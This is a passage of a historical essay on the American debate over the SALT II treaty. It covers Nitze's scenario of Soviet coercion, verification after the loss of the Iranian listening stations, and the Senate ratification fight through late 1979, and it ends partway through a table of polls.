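McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote to Brzezinski on 19 September 1978 that the vulnerability of the Minuteman was "unpleasantly real", and that in less than five years it would stop being the secure retaliatory force its designers had intended. He nonetheless called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible". Soviet records show that Bundy was somewhat too pessimistic about the silos, but he was right to judge their vulnerability separately from Nitze's scenarios. The United States could have good reasons to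 replace or protect a weakening missile force without believing that the Soviets would use the weakness in the way Nitze described.

### Whether a president would have to give in

American policy already offered a president more choices than the two in Nitze's scenario, destroying Soviet cities or surrendering. A presidential directive of January 1974 called for limited nuclear options. While the SS-18 was still in testing, an official statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine set the aim that the Soviet Union should have no wider range of options than the United States. Brzezinski and his military assistant, William Odom, worked on such options partly to keep a president from facing Nitze's choice.

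The surviving bombers could have carried out some of them. The Scowcroft Commission, in excerpts reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), credited bombers with excellent accuracy against a range of targets, though they would take hours to arrive. Nitze could reply that the Soviets would use those hours to fire any missiles in danger. That is a fair objection to using bombers to disarm the Soviet Union, but it doesn't apply to many other military targets, which could not move or be fired.

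Jervis suggested an even simpler response, doing nothing for the moment. If the Soviets destroyed the American silos and then made demands, the United States could refuse them and keep its submarines at sea. It could still destroy Soviet cities, so it would have no more reason to give in than it had the day before. The Soviet Union would have gained military superiority in a technical sense but would have no way to protect its people. Jervis thought deterrence depended on being able to destroy the other side's cities, and that having more weapons than the other side added nothing to it. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised the government, had made a similar argument in an exchange that the Congressional Record describes. He said neither technology nor strategy could stop the two countries from holding each other hostage.

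Jervis also noticed that much of what Nitze feared came from parity. A president would hesitate to attack Soviet cities because the Soviet Union could attack American ones in return, with or without the SS-18 and even if American silos were safe. The United States had lived with that problem for years before 1979, and no treaty with equal limits could have removed it. Vulnerable silos made it worse only because a Soviet strike could destroy the fastest and most accurate American weapons.

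Nitze believed that civil defence left Americans more vulnerable than the Soviets, who could evacuate or shelter much of their urban population while Americans had no such protection. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the 1976 hearing, was sceptical. He asked why a Soviet programme dating back to the Second World War had suddenly become so important, and why an administration worried about the Soviet lead was proposing to cut its own civil defence budget by about a quarter. At Plains, Carter's advisers had disputed Nitze's assumptions about civil defence. Without those assumptions, his case that a president would yield before a Soviet leader did is much weaker.

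Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, agreed only partly with Jervis. He wanted American forces that could respond at several levels of violence, so that no enemy could expect to be better off after a limited attack than before it. Jervis, who thought the outcome of such a conflict would depend on each side's willingness to run risks and not on the number of missiles left, criticised him for this. Brown therefore defended SALT II while accepting part of the reasoning behind Nitze's scenario, which made it harder for the administration to reject the scenario entirely.

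### Soviet doctrine and Soviet missiles

Nitze thought Jervis was wrong to assume that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. Pipes had already set out the opposing view in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in the magazine *Commentary* in July 1977. American intelligence agencies moved towards his position. In their estimate of February 1978, they wrote that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

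Jervis agreed that Soviet military writers took the conduct of nuclear war more seriously than American ones did. He thought they sounded like soldiers anywhere, whose job is to win a war if one comes. He compared their weapons to insurance, noting that people do not usually assume a driver who buys a lot of it intends to drive recklessly. Jervis found considerable evidence that the Soviets wanted to do as well as possible in a war forced on them, but little evidence that they expected to coerce the West with the same weapons.

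Better evidence appeared in the early 1990s, when researchers under contract to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment interviewed senior Soviet officers who had worked on military planning in the 1970s and 1980s. Podvig reports that their testimony strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike or war-fighting capability. The officers had an interest in describing their plans as defensive, and Podvig accepts that the interviews needed support from documents.

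The Kataev papers and Russian official histories provide some of that support. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought what became known as the "small civil war" over nuclear strategy. They had a large force of vulnerable missiles, useful mainly in a first strike. They decided to build missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack and retaliate. They later spent heavily on mobile missiles, early-warning radars and satellites, and guidance systems that would still work after a nuclear attack on the silo.

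The Soviet Union also planned to stop at 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, which it intended to reach by the early 1980s. American intelligence, assuming that the Soviets would not observe SALT II, predicted in 1981 and 1982 that they would have about 10,000 by 1988.

Much of this evidence is ambiguous, because a country that planned to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation. Soviet decisions about accuracy are clearer evidence. In the late 1970s Soviet engineers were developing a much more accurate guided warhead, which the government considered deploying but did not. A government intent on destroying American silos would have had good reason to deploy it. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

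Podvig has strong evidence about Soviet war plans but weaker evidence about political aims, since missile records cannot show what Brezhnev expected to gain in a crisis. Podvig says the Soviets may have wanted political advantage. But the ability to destroy American silos could have made Soviet leaders bolder only if they believed they had it. They had their own test results, so they were better placed than anyone in Washington to know that their missiles were less accurate than the Americans feared.

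### Kissinger's change of mind

Henry Kissinger took both sides of the argument within five years. At a press conference in Moscow on 3 July 1974, he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and questioned what anyone could do with it when there were so many weapons. Nitze quoted the remark that year as typical of people who were ready to accept Soviet superiority for the sake of détente.

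In 1979 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had come to regret his answer, which had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He still thought an arms race was futile if both countries kept up with each other. But he warned that if the United States dropped out, a younger generation of Soviet leaders would probably work out what to do with superiority.

In Brussels on 1 September 1979, he explained more fully that American strategy had relied on superior nuclear forces to protect Europe, while the Soviet Union had always depended more on its local and regional strength. Even nuclear equality was therefore, he said, "a revolution in NATO doctrine". In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs that Time published in March 1982, he wrote that by 1973 the Soviets had matched the United States in numbers of delivery vehicles and led in throw-weight,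 and that an American resort to strategic nuclear war had become less and less credible.

This was a better argument than Nitze's scenario, which required a president to surrender after a limited attack. It required only that an American threat to start a nuclear war over Europe become harder to believe once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. But it concerned the end of American superiority, which had happened before SALT II, and defeating the treaty would not have restored that superiority. Nitze did not think anything realistic would restore it. He said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the Committee on the Present Danger had not sought superiority because regaining it would have taken something like the Soviet level of effort. He put that effort at 18 per cent of national output, against 6 per cent for the United States.

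### The evidence for political effects

In the same interview, Nitze agreed that superiority brings political benefits, but he said the relationship was not direct, because the weaker side knows it must show more courage and so may stand firm for a long time before it gives way. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both giving way and standing firm are consistent with it.

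His main example was the Cuban missile crisis, in which he believed American superiority had forced the Soviets to back down. In a later article, Jervis argued that the crisis looked more like a compromise as historians learned more about it, because Kennedy, despite a large nuclear advantage, was unwilling to withhold all inducements and push the Soviets as hard as he could.

Nitze also pointed to Soviet involvement in Angola and Ethiopia. He told WGBH that the Soviets had built up their nuclear forces so that the United States could not threaten to escalate when it opposed them in such places. That may well be right, but the Soviets needed only parity to cancel out that American advantage. Nitze himself had written in 1974, not long before the Soviets became involved in Angola, that nobody disputed the existence of rough parity.

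Poland was a harder test for Nitze, because the crisis there came when the window was supposed to be opening. In June 1981 he warned that the Soviets might not feel deterred from invading Poland or blockading Berlin again. They did neither, and that December the Polish government imposed martial law itself, with what Ronald Reagan's officials believed was the Kremlin's approval. Soviet restraint was not what Nitze had led people to expect, though one case cannot refute him, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to avoid an invasion.

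Some recent historians are closer to Nitze than to Jervis. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability in the START talks to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union, and that the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American position. If so, American leaders thought the balance was worth years of hard bargaining, long after both countries could destroy each other. This is good evidence that the balance affected what governments did, but weaker evidence that an advantage lets one country coerce another, because governments also compete for things that turn out to be of little use. *The Nitze Scenario* goes further and concludes that the SS-18 gave the Soviets a first-strike capability they could exploit in crises. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Podvig's figures, and the chapter gives no clear example of a crisis in which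 the Soviets exploited this capability.

Believing that the United States was inferior might have done harm even if the belief was false. The Scowcroft Commission, which had played down the danger to the silos considered in isolation, warned that coercion would be possible if the public or its leaders believed a Soviet attack might succeed. Jervis replied to this kind of argument that there was little evidence that foreign leaders followed the details of the nuclear balance, and that they got most of their information and ideas about it from Americans. If he was right, the committee's warnings could have helped to create the belief it feared. Nitze thought silence would be no better, because attempts to deceive the public or allies about the balance would backfire.

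### Afghanistan

Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as proof of what he had been saying, because it was the first time since the Second World War that Moscow had sent forces into a country outside the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in eastern Europe. He believed the Soviets would not have dared to do this in 1961 or 1962, when the United States was clearly ahead.

Nobody can test that claim directly, but earlier Soviet behaviour counts against it. The Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary in 1956, when American nuclear forces were far stronger than its own, and into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Invading Afghanistan was a real change, because it was outside the Warsaw Pact and the other two countries were members. But Afghanistan bordered the Soviet Union, and the United States had no commitment to defend it and had made no nuclear threat that the Soviets needed to neutralise.

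*The Nitze Scenario* is sympathetic to many of Nitze's concerns but favors a different explanation. In this account, the Soviets acted from desperation rather than confidence in their nuclear forces. Brezhnev feared that a government friendly to the United States would take power on the Soviet border, and he saw NATO's decision of 12 December 1979 to deploy new American missiles in western Europe as a sign that détente was dead.

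The fear about the border is the more convincing motive, because NATO decided to add missiles only in the month of the invasion. That decision may still have mattered by leaving Brezhnev with less to lose. If so, it weakened Soviet restraint, whereas Nitze had expected such moves to strengthen it.

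## The claims that SALT II would breed complacency and could not be verified

Nitze's argument about coercion depended on the Soviet Union being ahead, or about to be. Two other charges against SALT II would have applied even if the two countries' forces had been identical. Critics said a treaty would make Americans feel safe and leave Congress unwilling to pay for new weapons while the Soviet Union went on building. They also said the United States could not check whether the Soviets were complying. Much of their evidence for both charges came from SALT I.

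### The record of SALT I

Nitze thought SALT I had given Americans a false sense of security. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he expected the public to believe that SALT II was slowing the arms race, which would lead Congress not to fund new weapons and make the next bargain worse. Carter's team expected the treaty to make Congress more willing to approve new weapons.

The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) compared the promises of 1972 with what followed. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, had told senators that the United States must go ahead with the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and Site Defense, a system for protecting missile silos. When the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, only Trident was still viable. Schlafly wrote that the promise of the B-1 and Trident had "conned" the Joint Chiefs of Staff into supporting SALT I, and that no Trident was yet in the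 water.

Laird had also said that SALT I put brakes on the Soviet build-up. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs. The SS-19, one of the four, caused particular bitterness. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". When the Soviets refused an American proposal to draw the line at 79 cubic metres, the Americans simply announced their own interpretation. The SS-19 was more than 60 per cent larger in volume than the missile it replaced, and it fitted into a slightly enlarged version of the same silo.

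The Soviets had broken no rule they had accepted. But senators had approved SALT I partly because of American hopes about Soviet behaviour, and critics were right that those hopes had failed. The critics were less fair to Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator. The Heritage Foundation criticised him for saying that the Soviets would not be able to destroy anything like 95 per cent of American ICBMs within five years. Soviet test records have since shown that he was right.

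### Strategic spending from 1972 to 1981

The loss of the B-1 and Site Defense does not show that SALT I made Congress complacent. Carter cancelled the B-1 himself because he had promised to cut defence spending and thought cruise missiles on old bombers were a cheaper substitute.

Spending figures also suggest that Nixon and Ford were more responsible for the cuts than Congress. Moynihan (1979), in *The SALT Process*, an essay for The New Yorker, quoted the journalist Morton Kondracke as saying that strategic spending under the two presidents averaged about $10 billion a year, less than at the end of Johnson's presidency. Congress imposed some of the cuts, Kondracke said, but Nixon and Ford had requested most of them. Brzezinski added that total defence spending, after inflation, fell in seven of their eight years, so the decline must have begun before SALT I.

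Moynihan thought several causes had worked together. The Vietnam War made new strategic weapons politically difficult, détente gave presidents another reason to hold back, and many strategists believed that extra weapons added little once a country could destroy its enemy's cities. SALT I was part of détente, so it may have contributed, but nothing in these figures suggests it was the main cause.

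Total defence spending rose faster than inflation in each of Carter's first three budgets, while the SALT II talks were under way. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, put American strategic spending in 1979 at about $12 billion a year and Soviet spending at about $25 billion. Some of the American increase since the Ford years may reflect inflation.

Carter's officials expected strategic spending to keep growing under the treaty, though more slowly than without it. The Heritage Foundation's briefing on SALT II quotes their forecasts. Leslie Gelb of the State Department expected spending to rise by 20 to 40 per cent with the treaty and 50 to 60 per cent without it. Harold Brown estimated that American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion between fiscal years 1980 and 1985 with the treaty, and $60 billion to $80 billion without it. Rostow dismissed such savings as fanciful.

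Later events fitted the administration's expectation better than Nitze's, but they did not fairly test his prediction, which was about a treaty in force, because the Senate never approved SALT II. In September 1979, while it was considering the treaty, the Senate voted for larger defence budgets, which several senators had made a condition of their support. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter shelved the treaty and asked Congress for still more. Spending therefore rose both while ratification was possible and after it had become very unlikely.

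### Moynihan's complaint

Moynihan, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made almost the opposite charge, that the SALT process licensed both countries to expand their forces. Perry had testified in July 1979 that each country had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Moynihan expected the American total to grow from 9,200 to about 12,000 by the end of 1985, and the Soviet total from about 5,000 to about 12,000, all within the treaty's limits.

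He explained this by the position an agreement puts a president in. If the Soviets were building a fleet in the Caribbean, a president who objected could tell American admirals to leave the response to him. Once he had agreed that the Soviets could have the fleet, he could hardly refuse his own admirals one. Moynihan recalled asking James Schlesinger why the country was building submarines as big as the Trident, and Schlesinger answering that they were a concession made to get SALT I. Moynihan thought the MX was the concession made to get SALT II. The MX could destroy Soviet silos, so talks meant to keep both countries from acquiring counterforce weapons had ended with the United States building one.

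The origins of these weapons went back to 1966, before the treaties, but Moynihan had a good case that bargaining over the treaties helped get them approved. His case about the Soviets was weaker, and he admitted that both forces might have grown faster without any agreement. The Soviet Union had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the SS-18, and SALT II limited it to ten.

Moynihan also gave a more convincing version of Nitze's warning about Congress. He thought many liberals were keeping quiet about the MX to save the treaty, and would oppose the missile openly once the Senate had ratified SALT II and the cost to social programmes became clear. The larger budgets would then lose much of their support, even though he did not expect Americans in general to relax. The fate of Laird's programmes after 1972 shows that promises of this kind could fail, whether or not a treaty was to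 blame.

On 1 August 1979 he proposed an amendment under which SALT II would lapse unless the two countries agreed on "significant and substantial reductions" by 31 December 1981. He knew the Soviets might refuse, but thought a clear refusal was better than continued self-deception. The amendment would probably have ended the treaty early, since START later took nine years to negotiate.

These numbers also made Moynihan lose interest in whether the Soviets would cheat. Suppose, he reasoned, that they deceived the United States completely and reached 13,000 warheads instead of 12,000. If the extra thousand mattered, the 7,000 that the treaty allowed must matter more. This was a sound point about modest cheating on the total, but larger cheating would still have mattered. If the Soviets could secretly have tested and deployed SS-18s with 30 warheads each, they would have gained about 6,000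 warheads from those missiles alone.

### The loss of the Iranian stations

Under SALT II, each country would use its own satellites and listening equipment, which the treaty called "national technical means", to check that the other was complying. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Neither country was allowed to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide what the treaty limited.

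The United States watched Soviet missiles in three main ways. Satellites photographed silos, submarines and bombers. Ground stations and other receivers picked up the radio signals that missiles sent back during test flights, and ships in the Pacific observed where the warheads came down. Counting silos was fairly easy, but checking whether a missile was a new type was much harder, and the limit of one new ICBM for each country depended on that check.

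Under SALT II, a modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or another key characteristic changed by more than 5 per cent. Verifying this for an SS-18, which weighed about 200 tonnes, meant detecting a difference of about 10 tonnes in a missile that no American could examine. Two CIA listening posts in northern Iran had helped with such measurements, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). They were at Behshahr and Kabkan, both listed in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases in Iran* (2024). The United States lost both posts early in 1979, after the Iranian revolution.

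Moynihan also reported that Soviet agents had obtained information about Rhyolite, a major satellite system, in 1975, and later the operating manual for the KH-11, the most advanced American satellite in use. This made verification harder, because the Soviets had a better idea of what they needed to hide.

Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told senators in private that the United States could not fully make up for the Iranian stations until 1984. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, said their loss made verification impossible. Brown replied in a statement printed with The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that the United States would need only about a year to regain enough capability to verify the treaty. Each new or modified Soviet ICBM would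 need about 20 test flights over several years, so American analysts could miss some and still learn what they needed from the rest.

Brown was right that a long test programme is hard to hide. If the United States had a 50% chance of missing each test, its chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. But this calculation assumes that one good observation is enough and that the Soviets do not hide the same measurement in every test.

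John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat whom other senators looked to for guidance on verification, was not satisfied with Brown's assurances. He considered asking the Soviets to stop encoding test signals and to give advance notice of every ICBM test, so that American ships, aircraft and satellites could be in position to observe it. The treaty required notice of many launches but exempted single ones that stayed within a country's own territory. State Department aides thought Moscow would probably refuse to give notice of those.

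### Coded test signals

Test missiles radio performance data, called telemetry, to their designers, and American receivers could record it too. The Soviets could keep the data from the Americans by encrypting it, and the United States complained when they did. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the Soviets encrypted telemetry from an SS-18 test in December 1978 while Vance was meeting Soviet negotiators.

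On 23 December Vance raised an earlier case, from 29 July, with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported that Gromyko did not dispute his statement that the practice would impede verification. Gromyko also accepted revised wording on encryption. The final treaty allowed each country to encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of compliance.

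Rowny counted this compromise among the American concessions and called it a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. Under the rule, a country making a complaint had to argue that a signal it could not read contained information relevant to the treaty. If it explained which data it needed, it might also reveal what it could intercept.

American officials disagreed about how much this mattered. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reported that Turner had pressed Carter to take a firm position, and that some aides accused Turner of exaggerating the importance of telemetry and making a treaty harder to reach. Glenn, by contrast, thought Brown was playing down its importance.

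### "Verify" and "monitor"

A week before the treaty was signed, Nitze complained in a memorandum to himself that the executive branch had "done an Alice in Wonderland on us". The CIA now said it "monitored" Soviet weapons, so nobody could ask it whether the treaty was verifiable. A CIA spokesman drew the same distinction between monitoring and verification in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, calling verification "a policy function ultimately performed by the President".

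The distinction was reasonable. An intelligence analyst can estimate the chance of noticing a change in a missile, but someone else has to decide whether the change breaks the treaty and what to do about it. Nitze still had reason to be suspicious, because the new wording let the White House call the treaty verifiable without asking the CIA to say so.

Carter told Congress that if the Soviets cheated in a way that might affect the strategic balance, "we would discover it in time to respond fully and effectively". The administration did not claim that it would catch every violation, and by Carter's standard small ones could go unnoticed without making the treaty unsafe. Twenty hidden SS-18s, for example, would have added 200 warheads to the roughly 6,150 permitted on Soviet ICBMs, an increase of about 3 per cent.

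On 1 August, Turner, writing for the CIA (1979), gave Senator Church a public version of his own judgement. He was confident that monitoring of most provisions would be good enough to stop the Soviets gaining a substantial strategic advantage by cheating. For the few other provisions, he believed the Soviets would find the risks of cheating greater than the gains. This second belief was a guess about Soviet behaviour, and the critics had no reason to accept it as a finding about American monitoring.

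The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings* (1979), released in October, gave the most detailed public assessment of how well the treaty could be monitored. The committee had high or high-moderate confidence in monitoring most of the numerical limits, and high to moderate confidence in monitoring most limits on the quality of weapons. It had low confidence in monitoring some provisions, which it did not name in public. It expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity and continue nearly all their concealment.

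Even so, the committee found that the treaty improved American monitoring overall, because without it the Soviets could conceal and encrypt whatever they liked. This finding answered the critics better than Brown's timetable did. The United States needed to know about Soviet missiles with or without a treaty, and rejecting SALT II would not bring back the stations in Iran.

The promise to respond in time was more doubtful. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned about incremental violations, each perhaps too small to justify abandoning an agreement. A government that had worked hard for a treaty might also be reluctant to admit that the other side was breaking it. The Intelligence Committee found some support for this worry in the record of SALT I, when officials who needed intelligence about possible violations had not always received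 it promptly. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), Garn went further and accused the government of suppressing such information.

But complaints sometimes worked. SALT I had set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The committee reported that Soviet concealment had been growing, but stopped growing when the United States protested vigorously in the Commission. Moynihan, a critic of the process, found no conclusive proof of a major Soviet violation of SALT I, strictly interpreted.

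### The later accusations

In January 1984 Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report alleging seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements. Pike and Rich (1984), who analysed five of the charges for the Federation of American Scientists, noted that Senate conservatives had demanded the report. The charges under SALT II concerned new missiles, a mobile missile and encryption.

The most important of these disputes was over the SS-25, a mobile ICBM. The Soviets had already tested one new type, the SS-24, and the treaty did not allow a second. They said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, they encrypted more than 90 per cent of the SS-25's test data, which made it harder to settle whether it was new.

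Rowny and Glenn were right to worry about telemetry, since encryption obscured the measurements on which the 5 per cent rule depended. But Brown was right that the Soviets could not develop a new ICBM unseen, because American officials were disputing the SS-25's status while it was still in testing. The SS-25 also posed little threat to American silos because it carried only one warhead, like the small missile that the Scowcroft Commission wanted for the United States.

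Reagan stopped observing SALT II in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists his reasons as the SS-25, encryption, and more Soviet missiles and bombers than the treaty permitted. This was more than two years after his report to Congress, and the treaty would already have expired even if it had been ratified.

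## The Senate fight and the effect of Afghanistan

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter sent it the treaty on 22 June 1979, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Three committees held hearings, and the administration promised new weapons and bigger defence budgets to win over doubtful senators. On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. Whether the treaty would have passed without the invasion or was already likely to fail depends on how many votes it had in December 1979.

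### The votes at the start

Ratification needed 67 votes if every senator voted. In the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly for the treaty, ten leaning towards it, 20 undecided, ten leaning against and 20 firmly against, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. If those who were leaning voted that way, the administration had to win 17 of the 20 undecided, while the opponents needed four. John Glenn thought 30 or 35 senators were still in doubt.

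Alan Platt was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often worked for the Pentagon. In *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982), he argued that the administration had made its own task harder and had mishandled three senators in particular.

The Carter administration courted Senator Henry Jackson too much. It put several of his ideas into the proposal that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took to Moscow in March 1977. Critics measured every later offer against that proposal, and Jackson opposed the treaty anyway.

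The Carter administration neglected Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him. The White House did not consult Baker for about six months in 1977, while it was changing its negotiating position. In 1978 Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent, who was attacking Baker for voting with Carter on the Panama Canal. In spring 1979 the administration turned down Baker's offer to be an "honest broker" with sceptical senators. Platt admits that Baker wanted to be president and might have opposed the treaty whatever Carter did.

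In November 1977 Glenn made a simpler request, for a table showing how well the United States could verify the limits on each weapon. He got it from a middle-level official the following June, without the endorsement of the president, the CIA director or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

### The hearings

When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings in July, NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. fight starts* forecast a month of testimony and a Senate vote "perhaps in November". NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* reported that Cyrus Vance began by warning the committee not to try to shift the bargain further in America's favour. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, told the committee that he had withheld his support until intelligence officials briefed him on the loss of the Iranian stations. He now backed the treaty, but said that rejection "would not lead to Armageddon" and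 that approval would not bring a new era of cooperation.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had no power to approve or reject a treaty, but it held its own hearings on SALT II's military implications. Its *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980) lists the witnesses. Harold Brown testified first, on 23 July, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff followed over the next two days. Edward Rowny appeared three times between August and October, once on the same day as Paul Nitze.

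Brown had to defend the treaty without denying that the balance was getting worse. In his January 1979 annual report, quoted in *Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III* (Hoehn 1979), he wrote that by 1982 the balance after a Soviet first strike and an American reply would be "less favorable than we would wish", although the surviving American forces could still do enormous damage. He expected better bombers and submarine missiles to correct this, and thought a new ICBM that could survive an attack would reverse it. The Joint Chiefs similarly supported the treaty as a modest but useful step, and insisted that it would not be enough without new American weapons.

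Nitze and Rowny thus agreed with Brown about the direction of the trend but disagreed with him about how bad it would become and whether the treaty would help. Nitze sent Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, his September letter disputing Brown's testimony. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he later convinced himself that he had never told senators to vote against the treaty and had only wanted them to understand it.

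William Hoehn, who wrote his study for the Air Force, thought the treaty mattered less than either side supposed. He expected the balance to deteriorate until the mid-1980s, and thought it would make only a marginal difference whether the Senate "promptly ratified, rejected, or even amended into oblivion" the agreement. If he was right, senators who worried about the balance had more to gain from the defence budget, which Carter could change without Soviet agreement, than from the treaty's terms.

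### The price in missiles and money

Henry Kissinger helped turn the argument towards spending by telling senators that he could support ratification if they coupled it with a larger military programme. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* described senators of both parties as "dazzled" by him. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose vote both sides wanted, also pressed for larger defence budgets. Nunn had doubted the administration's competence since a closed hearing in October 1977, when Vance could not answer detailed questions and Nunn asked who was in charge of the negotiations.

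According to the U.S. State Department, the administration already planned to raise defence spending with or without the treaty, and Carter now added specific promises. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, endorsed the treaty on 25 October after Carter promised him in writing to press ahead with the MX and new cruise missiles (Guidry 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). The White House also promised more money for conventional forces, which the historian Matthew Oyos sees partly as a way to keep the military behind the treaty.

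Some people thought Carter was wasting money on the MX missile. *SALT and Defense*, an editorial in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the MX as the critics' "price for supporting SALT II" and put its cost at $33 billion to $40 billion. It argued that Minuteman missiles were not really vulnerable, so the country did not need to replace them.

The bargain also offered nothing to senators who wanted real disarmament. Platt names George McGovern, William Proxmire, Mark Hatfield, Adlai Stevenson and Daniel Patrick Moynihan as possible supporters who had come to doubt that the treaty was worth much. He blames the administration for deciding in the winter of 1977–78 to present SALT II as a small improvement on the way to a better SALT III. But on 1 November the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously accepted McGovern's declaration on the aims of SALT III, which went beyond annual percentage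 cuts and urged special efforts to control MIRVs (FAS Public Interest Report's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979)).

Carter also had to announce the promised weapons and budgets before the Senate voted, so a senator could welcome them and still vote against the treaty.

### Amendments in the Foreign Relations Committee

An amendment to the treaty's text would have sent it back to Moscow. Toon reminded the committee that in his toast at Vienna, Brezhnev had ruled out new terms, and that Andrei Gromyko, his foreign minister, had repeated this at a press conference. The treaty's supporters therefore called such proposals "killer amendments". They also worried about "godfather amendments", which were too politically attractive for senators to refuse.

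An amendment on heavy missiles could remove the inequality in two ways. The Senate could demand that the Soviet Union scrap its SS-18s, though the Soviets had refused to scrap even half of them in 1977. Or the Senate could claim an American right to build about 308 missiles of the same size. The second demand sounded more reasonable, but it would have allowed the United States to build a weapon its military did not want, and the Soviet Union would still have had to agree. The treaty that the committee sent to the full Senate included neither change. According to Guidry, the Backfire bomber was the only major issue the committee still had to settle by 25 October.

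In a secret session that day, the committee voted down Glenn's amendments on access to Soviet test data and on advance notice of ICBM tests, the second by 10 to 5. Glenn said he was disappointed but still hoped to be able to vote for the treaty.

On 9 November the committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, with Baker and Glenn among the six. Its report followed on 19 November, with supplemental and minority views (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Salt II Treaty* (1979)). Church had been sure of eight votes since October, so the long effort to answer objections gained him one more. The treaty won 60 per cent of the committee and needed 67 per cent of the full Senate, though a committee is not a fair sample of the Senate.

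### Cuba, Iran and the calendar

By then the Senate could no longer vote in November. At the end of August Church himself, who faced a difficult re-election in Idaho, had announced that a Soviet combat brigade of two or three thousand men was in Cuba. He said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the troops stayed. The brigade could not attack the United States, and Soviet soldiers had been on the island since the early 1960s. But the discovery made American intelligence look careless just when the administration was asking senators to trust it to verify Soviet compliance.

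The Armed Services Committee questioned State Department and CIA officials about the brigade in closed session on 10 September and did not return to SALT II until 9 October. The Soviet Union refused to withdraw the troops, and Carter had to argue that the treaty mattered more than their presence. Oyos thinks the affair hurt the treaty's prospects only temporarily. The delay may have mattered more than the loss of goodwill, because it helped push the vote past the end of the year.

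On 4 November, five days before the Foreign Relations Committee voted, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The crisis made the country angrier and Carter look weaker, but it was not the main reason for the next delay. In *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, a newspaper report from late 1979, Byrd gave two other reasons: the Senate was still busy with a tax on oil companies' windfall profits, and the Armed Services Committee needed a week or so to study the administration's five-year plan for military spending. The spending bargain, which was meant to save the treaty, was therefore also delaying it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Delay on SALT* reported a new plan to open the debate early in 1980 and vote in early spring.

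### What the polls asked

Pollsters asked about different things, so supporters could correctly cite large majorities in favour of arms control, while opponents could correctly cite polls showing that people had turned against SALT II.

In March 1977, 77 per cent of respondents to a Harris poll favoured a new agreement with Russia "that would limit the number of nuclear warheads and missiles". Over the next two years, Harris found between 67 and 80 per cent support for an agreement of this general kind. Most people knew very little about the negotiations. Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, joked that half the public did not know "the difference between SALT and pepper". In January 1979 a substantial majority could not tell CBS and the New York Times which countries were taking part.

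Support looked much weaker when pollsters asked about the treaty itself. Platt gives these results from two series of polls. NBC News and the Associated Press asked people whether they favoured or opposed "this new SALT agreement". Gallup counted only the views of people it considered informed, so its figures do not add up to 100.

| Poll | Date | In favour | Opposed | Not sure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
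| NBC News/Associated Press | April 1979 | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| NBC News/Associated Press | July 1979 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| NBC News/Associated Press | September 1979 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
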